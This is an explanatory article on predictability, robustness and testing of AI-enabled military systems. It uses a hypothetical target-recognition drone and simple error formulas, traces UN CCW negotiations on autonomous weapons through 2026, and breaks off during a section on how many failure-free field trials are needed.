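# Predictability and robustness in military AI, and international standards for testing them

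## What predictability and robustness mean for military AI

Armed forces, engineers and diplomats want military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) to be predictable and robust. A system is predictable if it behaves as the people responsible for it expect, and robust if it keeps working when the weather, the terrain or the enemy differs from what its makers expected. Weapons engineers long used the older concept of reliability, which is roughly how rarely a system breaks down. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a paper from the technology-ethics institute IEET, says a separate definition of predictability is needed because the older standards no longer suffice for increasingly autonomous machines.

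The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) traced how weak robustness can cause malfunctions, which can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. Problems can also arise less visibly when people misjudge a system's limits and rely on it too much or too little. Predictability also matters under the law of armed conflict, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do can hardly direct it lawfully.

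### The systems at issue

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor or command tool in which a learned model performs part of the task. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Target recognition software finds and labels objects in sensor data. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Decision-support software has a less direct role in the use of force. It sorts information for commanders, ranks possible targets or proposes courses of action. Press reports on the Israeli military's use of target-generation tools in Gaza drew attention to decision support. Israel has provided little information on how the tools work and denies that it uses AI to select targets without human involvement, according to Marijan's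 *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025).

Autonomy and AI overlap only partly. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition to advise a human operator. Autonomous weapons at the time generally ran on simple hand-written rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a separate class, with risks that come from the AI.

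Imagine a small drone with a camera and a neural network, a learned model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, that recognises armoured vehicles. The network gives each vehicle in view a score between 0 and 1, and the drone marks the vehicle as armoured if the score passes, say, 0.9. An army could use the same network in all three kinds of system. If the drone sends its marked picture to an operator who picks the target, the network does target recognition. If the drone dives on the marked vehicle by itself, it is an autonomous weapon system. If software at a command post collects marks from fifty drones and ranks them by urgency, the result is decision support. The network makes the same mistakes in each case, but different people are in a position to catch them, and in the autonomous version there may be nobody who can.

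### Five properties of one drone

The terminology was unsettled until recently, and to some extent still is. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study of the subject, described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable, and about how anyone could measure or enforce the right level of either. The study, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the demand that AI should do what people expect of it (predictability) and do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). Predictability has a technical side, which concerns the machine's output, and an operational side, which concerns what happens on the mission.

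| Property | Meaning | Asked of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical predictability | How well someone can foretell a system's output from its input and design | What score will the network give this picture? |
| Operational predictability | How well the people using a system can foretell its effects on a given mission | If a platoon sends the drone over this valley for forty minutes, what will it strike? |
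| Reliability | The probability of working as required over a stated period under stated conditions | How many of a hundred forty-minute flights in clear daylight go as required? |
| Robustness | How well performance holds when inputs or conditions depart from those expected, by chance or by an opponent's design | How many more vehicles does the network mislabel in dust, or under netting? |
| Understandability | How well a given person can grasp why a system does what it does | Can the operator tell why the drone marked that lorry? |

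The ICRC makes a similar distinction in different terms. It uses "narrow" predictability to mean knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, and "broad" predictability to mean knowledge of the outcome of activating it in a particular circumstance. An anti-personnel landmine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it very reliable and very predictable in the narrow sense, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The same is true of a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then dives on it. The user knows exactly what will trigger an attack, but not which radar the weapon will find, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

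Nobody can therefore judge predictability from the machine alone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarised the 2020 study as finding that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the surroundings in which it operates. A test pilot who has flown the drone over the same range for a year can predict much more of its behaviour than a conscript with two days' training who is flying it over a town. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point, that a reliability assessment is a guide to particular uses of a weapon and seldom supports a general verdict on it.

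A requirement that military AI be understandable leaves open how much must be understood, and by whom. Marijan distinguishes interpretability, the operator's understanding of how a model works and why it made a given decision, from explainability, a sufficient technical account of how the system arrives at its decisions. Wood describes explainable AI, a growing body of research that tries to supply such accounts. One method fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the outputs of the complex one and uses the simple model as the explanation, but Marijan points out that this only approximates what happens inside the complex model. The advocacy group Article 36 proposes a more modest requirement for commanders, who need not understand the programming but must know what falls within the weapon's target profile (the pattern of sensor readings that triggers it), including objects that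 nobody means to hit.

Other sources use the same words differently. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, which covers both technical and operational predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the term to everything from a single query to one system to forecasts of the whole field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns of poor reliability in unfamiliar environments, which is a lack of robustness under the table's definitions.

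### Average error and worst error

Two formulas turn most of this into something an engineer can measure. Call the network *f*, a picture *x*, and the correct label for that picture *y(x)*. Let *L* be the penalty for a label: 0 if it is right, 1 if it is wrong. Let *p(x)* be the share of all expected pictures that look like *x*. The average error is then

A = Σ p(x) · L( f(x), y(x) )

The formula adds up the network's errors over all the pictures the drone can expect to encounter, weighting each error by how often such a picture turns up.

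The second formula asks how bad things can get. Let *D* be a set of allowed disturbances, for instance any shadow over up to 5% of the picture and any camera tilt of up to ten degrees. None of them turns a tank into something else, so the correct label stays the same. Writing *x + d* for the picture after disturbance *d*, the worst error on that picture is

W(x) = max over all d in D of L( f(x + d), y(x) )

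W(x) equals 1 if any allowed disturbance makes the network make a mistake. Averaging W(x) over the expected pictures gives the share of them on which the network can fail.

Suppose testers run the network on 10,000 pictures and it mislabels 200. The average error is 2%. They then try shadows and tilts on each picture and find, for 4,000 of them, at least one that produces a wrong label. The worst error is therefore at least 40%. It could be higher, because testers can't try every disturbance and an untried one may work on the remaining pictures. Both figures are accurate for the same network, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise either.

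The average error rate is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the mix of pictures as much as on the network. Suppose 9,500 of the test pictures show clear air, with an error rate of 1%, and 500 show dust, with an error rate of 21%. The network then makes 95 mistakes on the clear pictures and 105 on the dusty ones, or 200 in 10,000, which is the same 2%. If half the pictures on the next campaign are dusty, the error rate rises to 11% with no change to the software.

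*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of robustness rules in European civilian law, argues that "robustness" means little until someone has specified "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In the formulas, *L* answers the first question, and *D*, or a change in *p*, answers the second. A penalty of 1 for every wrong label treats missing a tank and marking a school bus as a tank as equally bad. No army should accept that, and it might set the penalty for the bus at 50 instead. The choice of *D* matters just as much. The paper reports that the existing international standard document on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that puts no bound on *D*, so a drone would fail if it couldn't recognise targets with its lens cap on. The paper also distinguishes natural robustness, against disturbances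 that nobody caused on purpose, from adversarial robustness, against inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error.

### How the properties come apart

The drone's network is deterministic, meaning the same picture always produces the same score. Its users can still be surprised, because they do not know which vehicles will drive through the valley. Even an engineer with full access to the network usually cannot predict its score for a new picture without running it, so the scores for two frames taken a second apart may fall on either side of 0.9 for no reason anyone can identify. The ICRC observes that even rule-based systems are not predictable in the broad sense once the design is complex and the environment varies.

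Randomness can be compatible with planning. Imagine a different recogniser that has a 2% chance of mislabelling each vehicle, regardless of how it labels the others. Nobody can say which vehicles it will get wrong, but over 10,000 vehicles it will make about 200 mistakes, and in 19 cases out of 20 the number will be between roughly 172 and 228. A staff officer can use that range in planning. IEET's account of predictability covers this sort of case because it treats predictability as a matter of degree that can in theory be expressed as a probability.

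The mistakes of learned models are seldom independent. Suppose instead that 2% of the vehicles the army expects to meet carry a welded cage on the roof, and that the network misses every one of those and no others. The average error is again 2%. But cages are fitted in batches, so when the drone meets a convoy from the brigade that fits them, it misses the entire convoy. The average error helps predict how the network will do on the next ten vehicles if its mistakes are independent, but may be almost useless for this if they share a cause.

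A system can be predictable and still be wrong. Taddeo and colleagues apply predictability to both correct and incorrect outcomes, and a drone that marks every combine harvester as armoured is very predictable in that respect. Its crew can work around the error by keeping it away from farmland during the August harvest. More predictability is also not always worth having. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues place weapons on a spectrum of predictability whose two extremes are unlikely to occur in practice. They accept that a highly unpredictable component might be tolerable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. A drone that varies its route at random to avoid gunfire would be an example, provided that only the route is random. Their view makes it hard to classify weapons as predictable or unpredictable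 without first saying which effects matter and how much error is too much.

### Why there is nothing complete to check against

Engineers normally establish trust in software through verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the user's need. Both require a specification, which many older autonomous weapons have. For example, the ICRC describes air-defence systems that fire if an incoming object is on a certain trajectory and its speed is within a certain range. A tester can write down that rule, try values just inside and just outside the limits, and check whether the code follows the rule.

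Nobody can write the corresponding rule for a tank. A tank may appear from above at noon, from the side at dusk, half behind a barn, or with branches tied to the turret, and no list of pixel values covers all of these and excludes tractors. So the developers collect thousands of labelled pictures and use a training procedure to adjust the network's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The pictures serve as an incomplete specification, because they define the correct output only for the pictures in the collection. There is also no written record of which features the network learned to use. It may identify tanks by the shape of the hull, or by the churned mud that they leave behind.

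Engineers can still verify that the drone's network answers within its time limit, that the right version is on board, that no attack follows a score below 0.9, and that accuracy on a fixed set of pictures reaches 98%. They cannot verify the requirement the army cares about, that the drone marks armoured vehicles and nothing else. They cannot test every case, because the number of possible grey pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. The ICRC adds that testers cannot even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered.

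An army can still specify part of what a learned model should do. For example, it can require that a slight change in brightness never alter a label, and test for that without defining a tank. Robustness has become so useful to people who test learned models because it is one of the few requirements they can state precisely. However, it only requires consistency, so a network that consistently labels a school bus as a tank will satisfy it.

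A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a specification requires a drone to identify armoured vehicles with 98% accuracy, and the drone does so on a battlefield littered with burnt-out wrecks. It correctly marks the wrecks as armoured vehicles, but the user needed a drone that finds tanks still able to fight, which the specification did not require.

### Testing and the operating envelope

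With no complete specification to verify against, assurance depends mostly on test and evaluation, which means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Testers combine physical trials with computer simulation. Simulation lets them cover more scenarios, but they must also check the simulation against the world, a process the ICRC fears can go on indefinitely. The result is an estimate, and the network's own scores do not improve it. The ICRC asks what "94% pedestrian" from a self-driving car's image-recognition system means for predictability, and whether 99.9% would be enough. Similarly, a score of 0.94 from the drone need not mean that 94 in 100 vehicles given that score are armoured. Testers have to check that separately.

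*AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends modular testing and then gradual fielding within clearly defined limits, with testing continuing throughout the weapon's life. Those limits are the operating envelope (some authors say "operational design domain"), the stated conditions for which a system has passed its tests and been approved. The drone's envelope might be daylight, no snow, open farmland, altitudes between 100 and 300 metres, and flights of at most forty minutes. Each limit rules out some possible surprises. The ICRC recommends limits of this kind on task, area, duration and environment, and gives the simplicity of airspace as one reason why an aircraft autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car.

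An envelope has to use terms that a crew can check before launch, such as light, height and season. The network responds to features it learned in training, which may not correspond to any of those terms. The convoy with the roof cages could drive across open farmland at noon, entirely within the drone's limits. Holland Michel (2021) argues more generally in *Known Unknowns* that users cannot always expect in the field the performance they saw in testing, and that some failures are certain to occur although nobody can say in advance what they will be. In UNIDIR's announcement of that work, he called autonomous systems "unique" among complex weapons in this respect. That probably goes too far for weapons as a whole, given what the ICRC reports about rule-based systems in changing surroundings. The claim fits learned models better, because their developers cannot consult a written rule to predict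 the next failure.

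## The legal demand for predictable weapons and the talks at the United Nations

The legal demand for predictable weapons comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which requires the people who plan and order an attack to judge its likely effects before it begins. No treaty in force expressly requires weapons to be predictable. Most of the relevant written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to it, but customary law binds every state to the protocol's core rules on attacks. For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have debated whether autonomous weapons need further rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

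### What a commander has to foresee

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or their property. A soldier with a rifle picks the target and then fires. The autonomous version of the drone described earlier selects the vehicle itself, so its commander aims only by deciding where it flies, for how long and with what target profile. If she does not know that the network also scores combine harvesters above 0.9, she has unintentionally ordered an attack on them as well.

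The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates, so the attacker must forecast both. The rule of precautions adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander choosing between a drone and a guided shell therefore needs some idea of which would do less harm in the circumstances of the attack. She also needs to be able to tell when the drone is going wrong, so that she can recall it in time.

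Additional Protocol I also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Biological weapons are the usual example, since nobody can confine an epidemic to one side of the front. A drone with six hours of fuel, a wide search area and a recogniser that fails in ways its users do not understand could fall under the same ban. But the same drone might be lawful over a stretch of desert that the army has checked and found empty of civilians.

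Article 36 of the protocol, from which the advocacy group takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States therefore face these questions while designing or buying a weapon, and their reviewers need evidence of what it will do on a battlefield they have not seen. Drawings and range tables supply most of that evidence for a shell, but for a learned model it has to come largely from tests.

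Learned models are also easier to change than shells. Suppose the drone passes its legal review in March, and in June its makers retrain the network on pictures of new camouflage. The airframe, the warhead and the name stay the same, but the network may now make different mistakes. One of the disputes in Geneva was over whether the state must then conduct a second review.

### The Red Cross proposal for a ban

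Since 2021 the ICRC has called for an express prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Although the general rules already forbid indiscriminate attacks, the ICRC argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons should turn them into specific rules that developers and users can follow.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed a draft with two provisions that would have done much to achieve this. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack could not be anticipated and limited. The other required these weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. A system is traceable if investigators can later reconstruct what it did and on what inputs. The ban on use concerns operational predictability, and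 the required qualities mostly concern the machine, so the radar-hunting weapon described earlier could have all four qualities and still fall under the ban.

The ICRC also asked for two additions that would leave commanders with less to predict. One would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is a military objective whatever it is doing, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the time the drone arrives. Commanders must predict what the network will recognise in either case, but for a bus they must also predict how people will be using it.

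The second addition was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law, because the law protects wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Whether a soldier is surrendering can change within a second or two, and the signs of surrender vary.

### Artillery scatters too

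Armies already use weapons whose exact effects nobody can foresee. The law does not prohibit artillery, even though a gunner cannot predict exactly where a given shell will land, so it may seem unfair to require a drone to be more predictable.

Some invented numbers show what the gunner does know. Suppose shells scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 40 metres both along and across the line of fire. The chance that a shell lands more than *r* metres from the aim point is then

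P(r) = exp( −r² / (2 · 40²) )

This comes to 4.4% at 100 metres and about 0.09% at 150 metres. If the battery fires twenty shells at a target with a school 150 metres away, the chance that at least one lands that far from the target or farther, in any direction, is just under 2%. If the school is 100 metres away, the chance rises to 59%. A real calculation would add the radius of the blast but would work the same way. The commander cannot predict where any one shell will land, but she can compare the risks at the two distances, and she has grounds to look for another weapon when the school is 100 metres away.

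Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone attacked one wrong vehicle in 1,000 attacks during its trials, which is close to the shell's odds at 150 metres. The wrong vehicle was a lorry loaded with drainpipes. The network classified it as a rocket launcher and will do the same with every similar lorry. In a district where contractors are laying drains, a fifth of the vehicles the drone attacks may be pipe lorries. It would then make ten mistakes in fifty attacks, while the trial figure predicts 0.05. If the testers worked out the cause of the error, the commander can ask about roadworks before she launches. Otherwise she has only the trial figure of 0.1%, which seems as reliable as the gunner's but is too low by a factor of 200 in this district.

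So the better answer to the artillery objection is that the commander's knowledge of the spread matters more than its width, though width still matters. In 2007 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the Orkan, an unguided rocket fired there from the limit of its range, could not hit specific targets. It was well known to scatter, and this counted against the people who fired it at a city.

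The objection still has some force. Range tables are reliable only if somebody has measured the wind and entered the right coordinates, and they do not account for a gunner who has marked the wrong village on his map. Soldiers also misidentify vehicles, often for reasons they cannot explain afterwards. If drones made fewer mistakes than gunners over a whole war, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths. However, the law judges each attack by what the attacker could expect from it, and a good average over a war is little help to a commander who cannot tell whether a particular attack will go wrong.

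The law sets no numerical threshold for predictability. Its rules refer to harm that an attacker may "expect" and to precautions that are "feasible", and courts ask what a reasonable commander could have expected with the information available. How much predictability the law requires depends heavily on the surroundings. A commander can make up for a poor understanding of the weapon by knowing the place well, or by reducing the search area and the flying time, but she cannot launch a weapon near civilians with no basis for estimating the harm. The CCW's protocol on mines already sets reliability figures for some mines, but it is hard to see how one figure could cover both a desert and a market town.

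### From "anticipated and limited" to "can be understood"

Between 2024 and 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent thirty days of formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", intended as building blocks for an agreement whose legal force states had not yet decided. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks.

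The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL [international humanitarian law]". Additional Protocol I mentions only limiting effects, so "anticipated" goes beyond its wording. A user who confines a drone to an empty valley but cannot say what it will hit there would probably still comply, because the rule is qualified by "as required by IHL", and the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly what a drone will hit when there are no civilians to protect. Without that qualification, a strict reading of "anticipated" might prohibit such use.

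The draft recommended testing but did not require it, using "should" rather than "must" or "shall", which express a duty in diplomatic drafting. Before deployment, and as applicable over a weapon's whole life, states "should" ensure that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects are understood. They would do this through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of use in operational environments, and by training commanders and operators. The draft also recommended limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and a safeguard against systems that significantly change their own mission parameters through learning in the field. It contained no test method or pass mark and did not mention an opponent who tries to make the system fail. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in comments on the draft elements that more complex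 systems "could not reliably be tested in this way".

The December draft contains neither "predictable" nor "reliable". The version of 5 June 2026 contained both, according to Ireland's statement in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the experts finished. Brazil told the same meeting that every earlier version had contained the two words, but the December draft did not. The draft report of 7 July included all four qualities, and the ICRC's paper shows that it also called for testing in "realistic and variable" operational environments, with "variable" the closest the wording came to robustness.

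UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists one more draft, dated 3 September. By then the text no longer included the word "explainable", which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explained a smaller change in the same paragraph. He said that an understanding of the weapon is difficult to ensure, so the new text asked states to ensure that it "can be understood". The change matters because under the December wording a state should ensure that its commanders and operators do understand the weapon, while under the September wording it may be enough that they could, perhaps with help from the manufacturer's engineer.

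The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, after the chair had proposed to stop the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and attributes this to changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba described similar cuts at the preparatory meeting. Brazil and the ICRC also said that the prohibition on unpredictable weapons had been removed.

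| Text | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Qualities named | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Yes | None | "Should", with realistic simulations |
| 7 July 2026 | Yes | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | In realistic and variable environments |
| 3 September 2026 | Yes, over objections | Predictable, reliable, traceable | A clause that Russia wanted to shorten |
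| 4 September 2026, final report | No | None | Probably "should", without technical detail |

The "probably" in the last row is based on a statement by Türkiye's delegate. According to the United Nations transcript, shortly before the adoption she listed paragraphs that used "must". She named the paragraph on legal reviews but not the next one, where the drafts had placed testing. She said the list was incomplete, so the omission is suggestive but not conclusive. The choice of verb matters less in practice because the report creates no obligations. It only recommends that the parties endorse its elements, without prejudice to later discussions. The chair's own summary mentions measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, underpinned by a requirement that its use and anticipated effects "can be understood". France included the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the subjects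 still missing.

Additional Protocol I still prohibits its parties from using a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires, whether or not the report repeats the rule. But states lack an agreed statement of how the rule applies to a machine that selects its own targets.

### Why the wording met resistance

Some delegations had told the chair that predictability and the related terms were not agreed terms of international humanitarian law, and that states did not share an interpretation of them. The complaint has some merit, because engineers and lawyers use the same words so differently. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University tried to address it by offering definitions, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. She defined reliability as the probability of correct function, and predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior,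 and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. These definitions would have been a start, but the second leaves out unforeseeable conditions, in which learned models are most likely to behave unexpectedly.

Vagueness alone is unlikely to explain the deletion. The law of armed conflict already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which states have never defined numerically, and a rule that autonomous weapons must be adequately predictable would have been no vaguer. The rule would also have given critics a new ground for questioning a particular weapon, so states that develop such weapons had reason to be wary of it.

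The United States said it had consistently raised technical concerns about the paragraph on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that the paragraph overlapped with others and asked what was wrong with language the group had agreed in earlier years. It had made a similar argument in 2025 about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US view that the phrase was new, that humanitarian law did not require it and that states interpret such terms differently.

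Russia preferred "must not be used" to "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use", and called the change stylistic. Norway, Switzerland and Austria wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because they favour a two-tier agreement that bans some weapons and regulates the rest. Russia also proposed adding a passage from 2019 under which states must consider the risk of civilian casualties and "should" consider other risks, such as unintended engagements and loss of control, "as appropriate". A duty to consider a risk is much easier to satisfy than a ban, though Russia did not offer the passage as a replacement for the ban.

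Russia found the draft's testing clause heavy and proposed a shorter one, under which states would assess performance, with realistic simulations, "in the expected operational environments". The July draft had referred to "variable" environments. Robustness can be tested only outside the expected conditions, so this small change in wording could remove robustness testing, the more demanding half of the assessment.

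States also disagreed about legal review. Türkiye refused to accept phrases from Article 36 as though they bound states outside the protocol. The United States wanted to delete the word "must" and could not accept a second clause, on reviewing modified weapons. The United Kingdom pointed out that this clause was flawed because it dealt with whether the modification complied with the law, rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. The final text kept "must", which Türkiye accepted on the understanding that each state reviews weapons according to its own existing obligations, but omitted the clause on modifications. France, Ireland and the United States all said afterwards that the issue of modifications remained unresolved. This is a serious gap for weapons whose makers can retrain them between missions.

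### An instrument by 2028

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The conference decides by consensus, so majority support was not enough. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

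The new mandate gives the experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

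The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 states wanted a treaty soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, gives much the same account.

The American delegation told the preparatory meeting in September that states have not finished working out how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more meeting time and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they meet their obligations, because the technology and state practice are changing fast. This is a reasonable programme for experts, and it need not delay a treaty if negotiations run in parallel. Norway suggested a similar approach, with expert meetings alongside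 negotiations, and noted that states had worked this way on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

Russia went further, telling the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent. That could be true of some weapons in some settings, but it depends on evidence of how they behave in use, and Russia offered none in its statement. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The News International reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings.

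China's position has been less clear. It supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that all sides could accept. During the September drafting, it told the group that it had made concessions but still had concerns about particular paragraphs, which it did not identify in that statement. The two news reports that list the opponents of binding rules do not mention China.

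Supporters of a treaty have different reasons for wanting one. Austria fears that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. New Zealand wants common obligations and standards that would strengthen compliance. Brazil and Mexico are most concerned about speed, since the weapons are developing faster than the diplomacy. Most supporters consider the September report weak but sufficient, arguing that negotiators can restore what it lacks. Norway listed the missing language on reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability among the report's shortcomings, but said that negotiators can and should resolve the outstanding issues.

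Singapore made the best argument for patience. It shares the aim of binding rules, but said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed outside it. India also wanted further deliberation, warning against stigmatising new technology and saying that states face different security realities. Singapore's argument is strong for the great powers' weapons but weaker for everyone else's, because a treaty would still bind the states that joined it, including those that buy autonomous weapons from abroad and need to know what to ask the seller.

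The ICRC called the November outcome a missed opportunity. According to Anews, the ICRC repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also noted that 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution the month before that called for negotiating an instrument. That number is far larger than the 76 or the nearly 100, but a vote in New York commits a state to less than a negotiation in Geneva would, and no single state can veto a resolution there.

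## What field trials can show, and how many are needed

A full test campaign for a learned model starts with stored images and continues after troops begin using the weapon in war. The tests become more realistic as the campaign goes on, but the early ones are cheap enough to run by the thousand, while the late ones are expensive and produce few results.

### From stored pictures to the battlefield

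The campaign for the drone described earlier would begin by testing its network alone on held-out data, which are labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes three common measures. Accuracy is the share of all the network's labels that are right, precision is the share of its marks that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that it marks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test pictures show an armoured vehicle, and the network marks 190 of them but also wrongly marks 95 pictures of tractors and lorries. Its accuracy is 98.95% and its recall is 95%, but its precision is only 67%, because 95 of its 285 marks are wrong.

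Held-out pictures measure how well the network performs on pictures similar to those it was trained on. If the developers took their training and test pictures from the same video, a good score may reflect little more than memorization. Government testers cannot always check for this because, as Seif and colleagues note, they may not have access to the company's training data. But the military may have pictures that are too secret to give to the company, and these make a good independent test because the developers cannot have trained on them.

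A simulated drone can fly ten thousand sorties overnight, including some over a crowded market, where no range officer would allow a real flight. Simulation can show that the drone loses track of vehicles when it turns into the sun, but only if the programmers modelled glare, and it will miss the effect of dust on the lens if they forgot to include dust.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the drone's real computer to a rig that feeds it artificial pictures and position signals. They may find that the processor overheats, or that labels arrive half a second late, after the drone has passed the vehicle, but they will not learn how vibration affects the camera. Rigs like this also let testers include friendly forces. Evaluators of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, need one to present a battalion with realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft at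 the same time.

In developmental trials, engineers test the whole drone on an instrumented range. These trials expose faults in how the parts work together, but the range is a controlled setting and the engineers know the drone far better than its future users will. The engineers also fix the faults they find, so the drone changes during the trials.

In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the drone on realistic missions. Testers can see only at this stage whether crews misread the display, launch outside the operating envelope or approve every mark without looking. The results depend on how well the army has trained those soldiers. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. In it, Hawley recalls that he and a colleague examined a sample of operational tests in 1990 and found that poor preparation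 of the soldiers was one of the most frequent reasons for failure.

Monitoring after fielding is the only stage with a real enemy and the full range of weather, but mistakes at this stage can kill people. Monitoring can also supply many cases, though often without the correct answers needed to score them. A drone that hits a vehicle destroys much of the evidence of what the vehicle was, and nobody may ever learn about the tank it flew past.

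Older systems could go through the test sequence once, but Seif and colleagues argue that testers of AI-enabled systems must return to finished stages when a change in training data changes the system's behaviour. This is difficult for the Pentagon, where different organisations run contractor, developmental and operational tests for different purposes and have trouble combining the results. The US Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated testing that continues after the military has accepted the system.

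### The arithmetic of trials without a failure

Suppose the drone flies many trials and never attacks the wrong vehicle. How low a failure rate does that support? Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of getting through one trial without failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a small probability α, usually 5%, and ask for enough trials that a drone with failure rate *p* would get through all of them with probability α at most:

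(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the minimum number of trials:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Testers round the answer up. For small *p* and α = 5% it is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

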